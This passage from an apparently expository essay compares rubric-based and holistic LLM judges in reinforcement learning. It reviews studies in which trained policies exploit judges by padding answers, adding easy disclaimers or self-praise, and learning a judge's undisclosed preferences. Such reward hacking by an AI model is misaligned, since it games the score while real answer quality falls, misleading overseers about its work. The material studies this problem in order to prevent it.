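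In ethics, it may be harder to stop a judge from supplying reasoning that an argument leaves out. Philosophers learn to read charitably, which includes filling in a premise that the writer plainly intended. This helps readers understand an argument, but a judge that does it during training rewards the policy for leaving the premise out.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that made none of these errors could still train a policy badly if the rubric omitted something important.

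To isolate this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same models gave both sets of verdicts, a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

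Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

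Only completeness improved, and the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the overall decline by more than half in both domains but didn't eliminate it. Even in science, where the decline was smallest, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria, which reward including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence advising the reader to see a doctor is easy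 to write and fits almost any medical question. A sentence granting that reasonable people disagree would be just as easy to write and would fit almost any moral essay.

This imbalance is hard to avoid, because people can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are less lopsided, but presence criteria still carry 76.1% of their weight. The Himalayan rubric from *MoReBench* has much the same imbalance. A policy trained on such a rubric could write that every patient's equal claim requires an equal chance, then say two paragraphs later that parents of young children should get extra lottery tickets. Both points might earn credit, and the contradiction would not lower the score unless the rubric included a criterion for consistency.

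This study has only correlational evidence that the imbalance causes the decline. When the policy answered the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01), so these answers apparently had more errors because they made more claims. But any two things that rise during training will correlate in this way. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, which they think fits its more balanced rubrics. But that balance cannot explain why the answers themselves declined less there, because the policy never trained on those rubrics.

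Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later changed the reward directly. In *Eat Your Precision*, they trained the same small model on the same medical prompts with a different judge, then compared it with the untrained model using the same rubric-free instructions. The policy trained with the usual rubric reward won 3.1% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 9,195 characters. In one answer about a cough, the policy signed off and then answered the question again at greater length, several times. In a physics problem, it calculated the right result and then added a check that contradicted that result.

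Ryu and colleagues tried increasing the weight on avoiding faults, but the win rate rose only to 8.5%, which suggests that the imbalance in weights was not the whole problem. They also tried adding two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, which gave a win rate of 4.3%. These criteria probably had little effect because they are all-or-nothing. A long answer almost always contains something unnecessary, so all 16 answers to a prompt may fail the first criterion, which then has no effect on training.

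A third change worked. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and measured precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. They combined precision *P* with the usual rubric score *C*:

$$r = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

An answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.32 rather than the simple average of 0.5, so the policy can't make up for padding by covering more criteria. Under this reward, the trained policy won 68.0% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters. It met 32.5% of the rubric by weight, compared with 35.7% under the usual reward and 22.6% before training. This is much better evidence about the cause than the correlations, because penalizing unneeded and false sentences reversed the result.

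It might not help with essay B, though. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the rubric's criteria, so if the rubric lists fairness, need, age and dependents, each of essay B's brief mentions is necessary. A judge also can't check whether past contribution to society strengthens someone's claim to treatment in the way it can check whether a drug treats coughs.

Other explanations are possible, and the decline may not occur in every kind of writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it to adding up separate marks. The paper also compares trained policies with untrained ones in four domains, using two judges that had no rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

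| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, training against a rubric produced answers that both judges almost always preferred. A moral essay is a piece of writing, but like a medical answer it can be thorough and wrong, so neither the writing result nor the medical result clearly applies to moral essays. The science row also shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of reference judge.

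### A signal for when to stop

Running a panel of expensive models throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It relies on a model doing far better with the rubric in its prompt. Before training, the medical model scored 0.75 on the panel's marks with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

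The answers written with the rubric in view can therefore serve as a target. At each test, the policy writes ten such answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the policy with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable the same answer is without it. They average the logarithm of the probability over the tokens, the words or word fragments that the model produces, and take the difference:

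$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

The gap, Δ, is normally negative. At −0.5, each token is typically about 1.65 times as probable with the rubric as without it. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's usual answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap followed the reference score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training score showed no sign of that peak. Longer answers don't seem to explain the pattern, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

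Stopping where the gap was smallest had a modest benefit. In medical runs with the weak judge, at three model sizes, it left the reference score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best. Stopping where the training score peaked left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

A developer can use the gap to detect that the policy has started exploiting the judge, but not that the rubric omits something, because the gap tracks how well answers meet the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. A policy that was learning to write like essay B would also seem to be making steady progress.

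### What follows for holistic judgment

The judges without a rubric noticed a decline that the rubric scores didn't show, but this doesn't establish that holistic grading is better. The policy had trained against the rubric and never against those judges, so it had not been rewarded for finding whatever weaknesses they have.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two scores that diverged both came from reward models that gave one overall number, so the scoring format does not explain the divergence. The difference was that one model had been the target of optimization and the other had not. Scale AI's result has the same structure, so it shows that rubrics can fail under optimization pressure but leaves open whether holistic judges would fail too.

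The rubric-free judges weren't purely holistic either. They were instructed to rate five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible advice for medicine, but it directs the judges' attention to the fault that rubric training produced. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's marks on individual criteria against human experts, but not its overall preferences, so we don't know how often physicians would prefer the untrained answers. They also trained only once in each setting. That is less worrying now that Ryu and colleagues have found the same reversal, although they too used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

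A fair test would train one policy against a rubric and another against a holistic judge, under equal optimization pressure, and have independent experts compare the results. Ryu and colleagues ran part of this test. In one run, they rewarded the policy when the judge preferred its answer to one from the untrained model. The resulting policy won 65.4% of the final comparisons, against 3.1% for the policy trained with the usual rubric reward, and its answers averaged 3,584 characters. It met 27.5% of the rubric by weight, more than the untrained model but much less than the rubric-trained policy.

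This is the best evidence here for holistic judgment, but the comparison favored it in some ways. The judge also saw the rubric, and it was told to consider coverage, correctness and necessity, which are close to the qualities in the final test. In both training and testing, answers were also judged on whether they were better than the untrained model's. The reward based on precision did slightly better while still using a rubric, so a holistic verdict isn't the only way to avoid the decline. Still, adding correctness and necessity to the rubric as two more criteria had barely helped, while training with a judge that weighed them in a single verdict produced a much better policy.

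That judge held up for one fairly short training run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against other judges that gave a single overall score, and the policies learned to exploit those judges. Some of the resulting answers even fooled stronger judges of the kind that researchers use as a reference.

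## Summing the criteria or reading the argument as a whole

Replacing a rubric with a holistic judge usually changes both what the judge looks for and how it turns its findings into a score. The September 2026 study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolated the second change by keeping a set of medical criteria fixed and varying how a judge turned them into a score. Additive scoring did much worse than the alternatives, but on a separate set of physicians' criteria, all of these methods left the policy worse than it was before training.

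### How easy points make up for hard ones

In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for any missed criterion by meeting others of equal total weight. The table applies an invented rubric to the two lottery essays. The rubric has nine presence criteria worth 1 point each and two harder criteria worth 2 points each.

| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear conclusion | 1 | Yes | Yes |
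| Appeals to fairness | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions an objection to lotteries | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions what patients stand to gain | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions dependents | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mentions past contribution to society | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mentions public trust | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the cost of administration | 1 | No | Yes |
| Notes that moral theories differ | 1 | No | Yes |
| The premises support the conclusion | 2 | Yes | No |
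| Answers the strongest objection | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **13** | **8** | **9** |

Essay B wins even though it fails both criteria that test its reasoning, because it makes up the 4 points with five passing mentions that A's argument didn't need. Chen and colleagues define a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent criteria. Independent criteria suit a list of facts, but whether a premise matters in an argument depends on the other premises.

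Training rewards the policy for exploiting this. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water. A small model can already produce the reminder, but it often gets the clinical reasoning for the decision wrong, so the reminder is the easier way to gain points.

The ProRubric paper, which proposes a scoring method of that name, measured this incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Under additive scoring, naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could test moral essays the same way, by deleting A's reply to the objection, separately adding a sentence about dependents, and comparing how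 much each edit changes the score.

### Making criteria count together

ProRubric limits compensation by having a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{1}{W} \sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* (or avoids the fault, for a negative criterion) and 0 otherwise. *G<sub>k</sub>* is the set of criteria in group *k*, *W<sub>k</sub>* is the sum of the absolute values of their weights, and *W* is the sum of *W<sub>k</sub>* over all groups.

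For the lottery essays, the five mentions that only Essay B makes can form one group, worth 5 points. The conclusion and fairness criteria can be grouped with the support criterion, for 4 points, and the objection and patients' gains criteria with the reply criterion, for another 4. Essay A completes both 4-point groups and keeps its 8 points out of 13. Essay B completes only the group of mentions, so its score falls to 5.

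The result depends on sorting the criteria by their role in the argument. If "Appeals to fairness" and "Mentions public trust" swapped places, A would lose every point in the support group because it doesn't discuss public trust. It would then score 4, and B would win with 5.

Grouping also increases the effect of a marking error. If the judge wrongly decides that A's premises don't support its conclusion, A falls to 4 points and loses. If it wrongly decides that B's premises do support its conclusion, B rises to 9 and wins. These errors are likely to occur on the criteria that matter most. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models mark reports from AI research tools, the models disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth.

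If the judge marks reliably, grouping gives the policy a better incentive. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that an answer meets criterion *i*, and assume that these probabilities are independent. The gain in expected score from improving on one criterion is then

$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a policy meets each easy criterion in the support group 90% of the time and the support criterion 10% of the time. A small improvement on an easy criterion then raises the score at a rate of 4/13 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.03, compared with 0.08 under additive scoring. For the support criterion, the rate rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so the policy now gains more by improving its reasoning.

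Grouping can't penalize faults that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric gives each group a failure clause, which describes a fault that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the original rubric's 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the likely tests, and communicating clearly. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. For a moral essay, the clause for the group on support might be "Fails if the conclusion would be just as plausible without the reasons given."

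In practice, the generator rewrites each group as a short paragraph and the judge gives one verdict on it, so no separate marks are multiplied together. The generator is instructed to write descriptions that a judge can apply only by reading the whole answer. ProRubric therefore sums a set of small holistic judgments.

### The same criteria, scored differently

The ProRubric team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three 300-step runs for each scoring method. Doubao-mini gave the rewards during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the final answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which are detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and training never used. These criteria test, for example, whether an answer states an emergency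 referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole-checklist scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 |
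| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Additive scoring lowered the policy's appropriateness by 28 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and whole-checklist scoring and ProRubric each recovered nearly 40%. Coverage also rose slightly, so the improvement did not come from leaving more out.

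The alternatives to additive scoring have scores too close together to rank. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave the groups in their original wording 22.4, whole-checklist scoring 21.6 and ProRubric 20.3, compared with 14.4 for additive scoring and 33.7 for the untrained model. For a larger policy with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek's judge gave whole-checklist scoring 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and additive scoring 29.5.

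Strict all-or-nothing groups don't seem essential either, since partial credit worked about as well. In all the better methods, no criterion earns credit by itself.

The team also tested other explanations for the damage:

- **Length.** Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. Long answers were therefore not the main problem.
- **Weights.** Tripling the weights of critical criteria, removing credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalizing unnecessary tests left appropriateness at 25.3.
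- **Drift from the untrained model.** A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's outputs move away from the untrained model's. Weak penalties barely helped additive scoring. The strongest raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was then only 1.8 points above the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little.

Larger weights would fix the lottery example. If the two hard criteria were worth 3 points each, A would beat B by 10 to 9. But reweighting fails when all eight answers to a prompt fail the support criterion, because its weight then makes no difference and the easy criteria still decide which answers training reinforces. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* likewise treats the weights and the method of combining scores as separate choices.

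Grouping also slowed the decline. In a repeat of the training runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps under additive scoring, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. By the end, it was 23.8 under additive scoring and 35.3 under ProRubric. A developer who stopped early would have seen a much smaller drop with ProRubric, though the policy was still getting worse.

Changing the scoring method therefore solved only part of the problem. Every trained policy in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The team points out that the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the detailed requirements, so training did improve coverage somewhat. But the answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800 under ProRubric and 10,700 under whole-checklist scoring. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can still earn some reward. Whole-checklist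 scoring has no explicit sum, so the judge must have been rewarding longer answers, or at least not penalizing them enough.

The rubric's content also mattered. The team added one heavily weighted criterion requiring an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under additive scoring from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With the same criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and whole-checklist scoring reached 44.1. Some of this gain was expected, because the criterion closely resembles the final test. Still, the result suggests that designers should fix both what the rubric omits and how it combines marks.

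The study shows the effect of replacing a fixed sum with an overall rating. It does not compare rubrics with purely holistic judgment, because the judge still had a written account of what to look for.

The appropriateness scores come from a model rather than from physicians. On HealthBench's test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' marks almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65), but did worse on criteria about the complexity of responses (0.45 against 0.57).

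### Science and writing

ProRubric compared medicine with other domains using four criteria that apply to any answer. An answer should address the main request first, fit the user's situation, omit unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how much training changed the average score.

| Domain | Additive scoring | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
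| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, changing only how the original criteria were converted into a score did little. Whole-checklist scoring and groups in the original wording each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science rubrics are short and often require a derivation, so just naming an item usually earns no points. But unrequested correct material still raises the score, and adding it can make a policy's answers less focused.

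The criterion "The premises support the conclusion" is closer to these science criteria than to a medical checklist. If the science result also applies to moral arguments, grouping such criteria won't be enough, and rubric writers will also have to describe clearly what a successful argument does.

On writing tasks, additive scoring improved the answers. The team doesn't know why, but suggests that policies trained this way may work new material into the text instead of appending it. Whole-checklist scoring did better still in the one run they tried, with a score of 66.0, against 58.4 for additive scoring in the matching run and 38.9 for the untrained model. But the four criteria mostly test focus and fit, so an essay could improve on all of them without giving a good reason for its conclusion.

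Additive scoring can also be the better choice when the aim is breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers that rewards covering many points, it beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1. A hospital committee that wants a list of every consideration before it deliberates may reasonably prefer something like essay B, but it shouldn't use the same score to decide which essay argues best.

### Why earlier studies favored rubrics

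The study by Gunjal and colleagues looks more favorable to additive scoring. They trained policies with additive scoring, whole-checklist scoring, and 1-to-10 ratings from a judge that saw no criteria. Whole-checklist scoring gave the best results overall, beating the judge without criteria by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. They called fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle", but policies trained with either rubric method beat the untrained model.

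The two studies agree that whole-checklist scoring beats additive scoring. They measured different things, so their findings on whether additive scoring does harm only seem to conflict. Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench's detailed criteria, which the later ProRubric study calls coverage. Additive scoring raised coverage in the ProRubric study too, from 26.6 to 32.1, and would have looked like a success there if coverage had been the only measure.

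The earlier study does give some evidence that written criteria help a judge. In a separate set of experiments, policies reached these scores on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts:

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

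Part of the rubric's advantage comes from the reference answer, which gives the rubric's writer information that a judge without criteria doesn't have. But rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote without a reference answer still helped, and the policy trained with them scored 32.7. GPT-4o-mini was also the study's standard judge, so the benefit didn't come from having a stronger model write the rubrics. Writing down what to look for apparently made the model a more useful judge, although a test that uses checklists favors policies trained on checklists.

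*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares additive scoring with holistic scoring by the same judge. For each user instruction, a large model wrote a checklist of requirements and scored each item from 0 to 100. The researchers then took a weighted average, with short programs checking requirements such as the use of a given word. In the holistic version, the judge gave a single score from 0 to 100 without a checklist. Both versions averaged 25 scores to reduce noise.

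| Test | Before training | Single verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist did best on all five tests. The first three measure whether a model follows explicit constraints, and the last two measure performance on general requests. The single verdict sometimes failed to distinguish good answers from bad ones. When grading translations into Spanish, the judge gave full marks to both a correct sentence and a garbled mixture of languages.

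This comparison involved much less optimization pressure than the ProRubric study. The starting model wrote two answers to each prompt, the judge scored them once, and training taught the policy to prefer the higher-scoring one. The judge never scored the new answers the policy learned to write, so the policy couldn't keep refining a trick that raised its score. Even so, in early experiments some policies wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers responded by adding a general requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

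The tasks were also well suited to checklists. A short list can capture nearly everything that matters in a request for a sentence containing the word "dense", but no similar list captures what makes a moral argument good. On the general requests in AlpacaEval, a specialized reward model that gives only one overall score beat the checklist, 44.8 to 36.2.

Together, the three studies suggest that written criteria help a judge, but that rewarding each one separately becomes harmful as training continues. For moral essays, this favors showing the judge a short list of criteria and asking it to assess the argument as a whole, or in a few large parts.

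### Which faults an essay may make up for

Whether moral considerations can compensate for one another is a moral question. A utilitarian would say enough extra years of life for some patients can outweigh unfairness to others. Someone who thinks every patient has a right to an equal chance would disagree. The lottery essays are partly about this dispute, so their grader shouldn't settle it in advance.

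Adding up marks doesn't by itself favor essays that weigh benefits against rights, since a weighted sum can give a high score to an essay that rejects all such weighing. The wording of a criterion can create that bias, however. In *MoReBench*, the rubric for the Himalayan case requires an answer to weigh at least two competing values. An essay arguing that the duty to a sick colleague overrides everything else might fail that criterion, and if the criterion were grouped with those for support, the essay would lose credit for its reasoning too. A more neutral criterion would require the essay to explain how the considerations bear on one another, including why one of them might exclude the rest.

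Faults of support are different. When premises support a conclusion only together, a good defense of one can't make up for the failure of another. Essay A depends on the step from equal claims to equal chances. Without that step, its other premises give no reason to hold a lottery, however well the essay defends them. Mentioning dependents and public trust wouldn't help either.

Independent arguments can compensate for one another to some extent. Suppose A also argued that a lottery protects doctors from pressure to favor their friends. If that argument failed, the argument from equal claims would still hold, and a good reader would lower the grade only slightly. A rubric that required every argument to succeed would penalize A for attempting a second one. A designer could instead put the criteria for each argument in a separate group and count only the best group, because adding the groups'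 scores would reward the policy for writing more arguments.

Support also comes in degrees. A premise may have a plausible but incomplete defense, which is better than none. Since partial credit did no clear harm in the ProRubric study, a rubric could include several levels of support.

Under grouping, essay B still earns 5 of 13 points for its list of mentions. If mentions should never make up for missing support, the rubric needs a stricter rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If support and reply were essential, B would score zero and A would keep its 8 points. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto for criteria it adds to block reward hacking. For moral essays, one such criterion could forbid listing considerations that the argument never uses.

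*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) offers a more selective rule, which makes the credit for some criteria depend on others. An essay would earn little for "explains why the objection fails" if it probably hadn't stated a serious objection. The rule doesn't affect unrelated criteria, but the rubric has to specify which criteria depend on which.

Strict rules can leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from, because all its answers to a prompt may get zero. ProRubric reports a similar problem when all the criteria were put in one group: in about two thirds of cases, all the answers to a prompt received the same reward. A veto is therefore safer for choosing among finished drafts, where the developer can ask for more if every draft fails. In training, it would make sense to start with partial credit for support and add the veto once the policy sometimes succeeds.

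Whole-checklist scoring leaves all these distinctions to the judge. A careful reader wouldn't need a map or a veto to see that B's mentions add nothing to its argument, or that A could still succeed if a second argument failed. In the editing test, the whole-checklist judge took off 4.5 points for an unnecessary high-risk test, although no criterion forbade it, but only 1.2 points when the most important advice was missing. A judge that overlooked a missing premise as easily would pass essay B, and the developer couldn't tell why from the single score.

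## How overall judgments are exploited

Averaging several verdicts removes most of the noise from holistic judgment, so the more serious objection is that a policy can exploit such judgment as easily as it can exploit a rubric.

### Picking the best of sixteen drafts

If a judge's score is the sum of quality, bias and noise, we can work out the harm each error does. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the same judge marked the same essay again. Bias is a reaction to some feature of the essay other than its quality, such as its length, so it would stay the same.

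Suppose a model writes 16 drafts whose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge would pick a draft that is on average 1.77 above the mean. If the judge's noise has the same spread as quality, the pick is only 1.25 above the mean. Averaging *k* independent verdicts on each draft divides the variance of the noise by *k*, and the expected quality of the pick becomes

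$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}$$

Eight verdicts bring it to 1.67, which recovers about four fifths of the loss. Even three would bring it to 1.53. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) similarly found that about three verdicts from real judges gave most of the achievable gain in agreement with people, although those judges used rubrics.

Now suppose the judge also likes an even-handed tone, which is unrelated to quality but varies just as much among the drafts. The table shows how far above average the chosen draft is in quality and in tone.

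| What the score contains | Verdicts per draft | Quality | Even-handed tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Quality and noise | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Quality and noise | 8 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Quality, bias and noise | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Quality, bias and noise | 8 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Using eight verdicts from the biased judge improves the pick only slightly and also selects more strongly for tone. No number of verdicts would raise the pick's quality above 1.25, which an unbiased judge with the same noise reaches with one verdict.

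The winning draft's score is a poor guide to its quality. With one verdict from the noisy, unbiased judge, the winner scores 2.50 above average, twice its real advantage. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the top score can keep rising as the number of drafts grows, even if all the drafts are equally good. The remedy is to choose the winner with some verdicts and score it with others. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) found that testing all candidates on the same items also reduces the exaggeration. Neither precaution corrects for bias, because a biased judge would favor the same tone again.

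Training amplifies bias but not noise. A policy can learn an even-handed tone, but it can't learn to get lucky marks, because nothing in the text causes them. If the developer trains the policy on the winning drafts and repeats the process, the new drafts will on average be better and more even-handed in tone, but their marks will be no luckier. Once quality becomes hard to improve, further gains in the score may come mostly from tone.

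*Checking the Checkers* gives a formula for how much random errors weaken the training signal when a judge only passes or fails answers. The signal falls to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ of its full strength, where ρ⁺ is the share of bad answers that the judge passes and ρ⁻ is the share of good answers that it fails. A judge that misgrades 20% of each therefore still provides 60% of the signal. A policy can exploit a systematic error in its favor if it can produce whatever triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

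Systematic errors that lower a policy's scores can matter too. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which used problems with checkable answers, a judge that systematically failed correct answers only delayed learning, as random errors did. When the judge rejected correct answers in English, for example, a policy could switch languages and still be correct. In ethics, such errors may do more than delay learning, because a policy marked down for defending an unpopular conclusion can recover those marks only by defending a different one.

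Adding different judges helps more than repeating one, but only with biases they don't share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the variance that comes from using *K* judges out of a panel of *K*<sub>tot</sub>:

$$\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K} \cdot \frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}$$

Here σ<sub>γ</sub>² measures how much the judges' leanings differ. With a panel of five, using three judges instead of one cuts the variance from the choice of judges to a sixth, and using all five removes it. But σ<sub>γ</sub>² only captures differences from the panel's average. If all five judges like an even-handed tone equally, it is zero, but the preference remains in the scores.

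### Finding a preference that nobody disclosed

In holistic grading, the policy has no list of criteria to optimize for. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, tests whether a policy can find a judge's preferences anyway. Its training environment, CHERRL, gives a judge a known preference without revealing it to the policy.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either general instructions or medical questions. One judge scored each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a single arbitrary feature. Training used only the total, but the researchers tracked the rubric score separately.

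The researchers tried four features on both tasks: certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a three-part structure. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. They dated its start to when the bonus was clearly inflating the total and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
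| Medical questions | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy didn't exploit warm closings on the instruction tasks or the three-part structure in medical answers. The researchers suspect these features were too rare there for the policy to find them in time.

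Discoverability is how soon a policy finds a preference. The researchers relate it to the odds ratio in the table, which they calculated from the first 60 training steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. On both tasks, features with higher ratios took off sooner. When a feature often appears in successful answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers successful.

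Six runs are weak evidence for this explanation, and the ratios are unstable. For certain words in medical answers, the ratio drops from 0.91 to 0.78 when calculated from only the first 30 steps. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset in that setting from step 133 to step 70.

Exploitability is how quickly a feature spreads once the policy has found it, and it seems to depend on how hard the feature is to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it used the right words every time but produced the three-part structure in only 66% of attempts. In training, the rewarded words went from 20% to 60% of medical answers in 18 steps, while the structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers to instructions. A larger bonus hardly changed how quickly the structure spread.

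A policy can therefore find a target it cannot see. It only has to produce the feature by chance occasionally and score higher when it does. This weakens the case for holistic judgment based on the claim that rubrics give policies a fixed target, because a judge's stable preferences are still targets without written criteria.

The experiment concerns judge bias, which can affect either format. It doesn't show that holistic grading is worse, because CHERRL's judge also used a rubric. The bonus was unusually easy to learn from, since it was worth half the rubric's range and didn't depend on the rest of the answer. A holistic judge that rewards warm closings only in some essays would give a weaker and less consistent signal.

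An outside judge could miss the damage. The policy rewarded for self-praise on instruction tasks scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5, where a model judge compares whole answers. The researchers suggest that the hacked answers happened to match that judge's preferences.

### What judges like besides quality

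Real judges differ in their preferences about length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference for length, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The last two marked down filler but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones.

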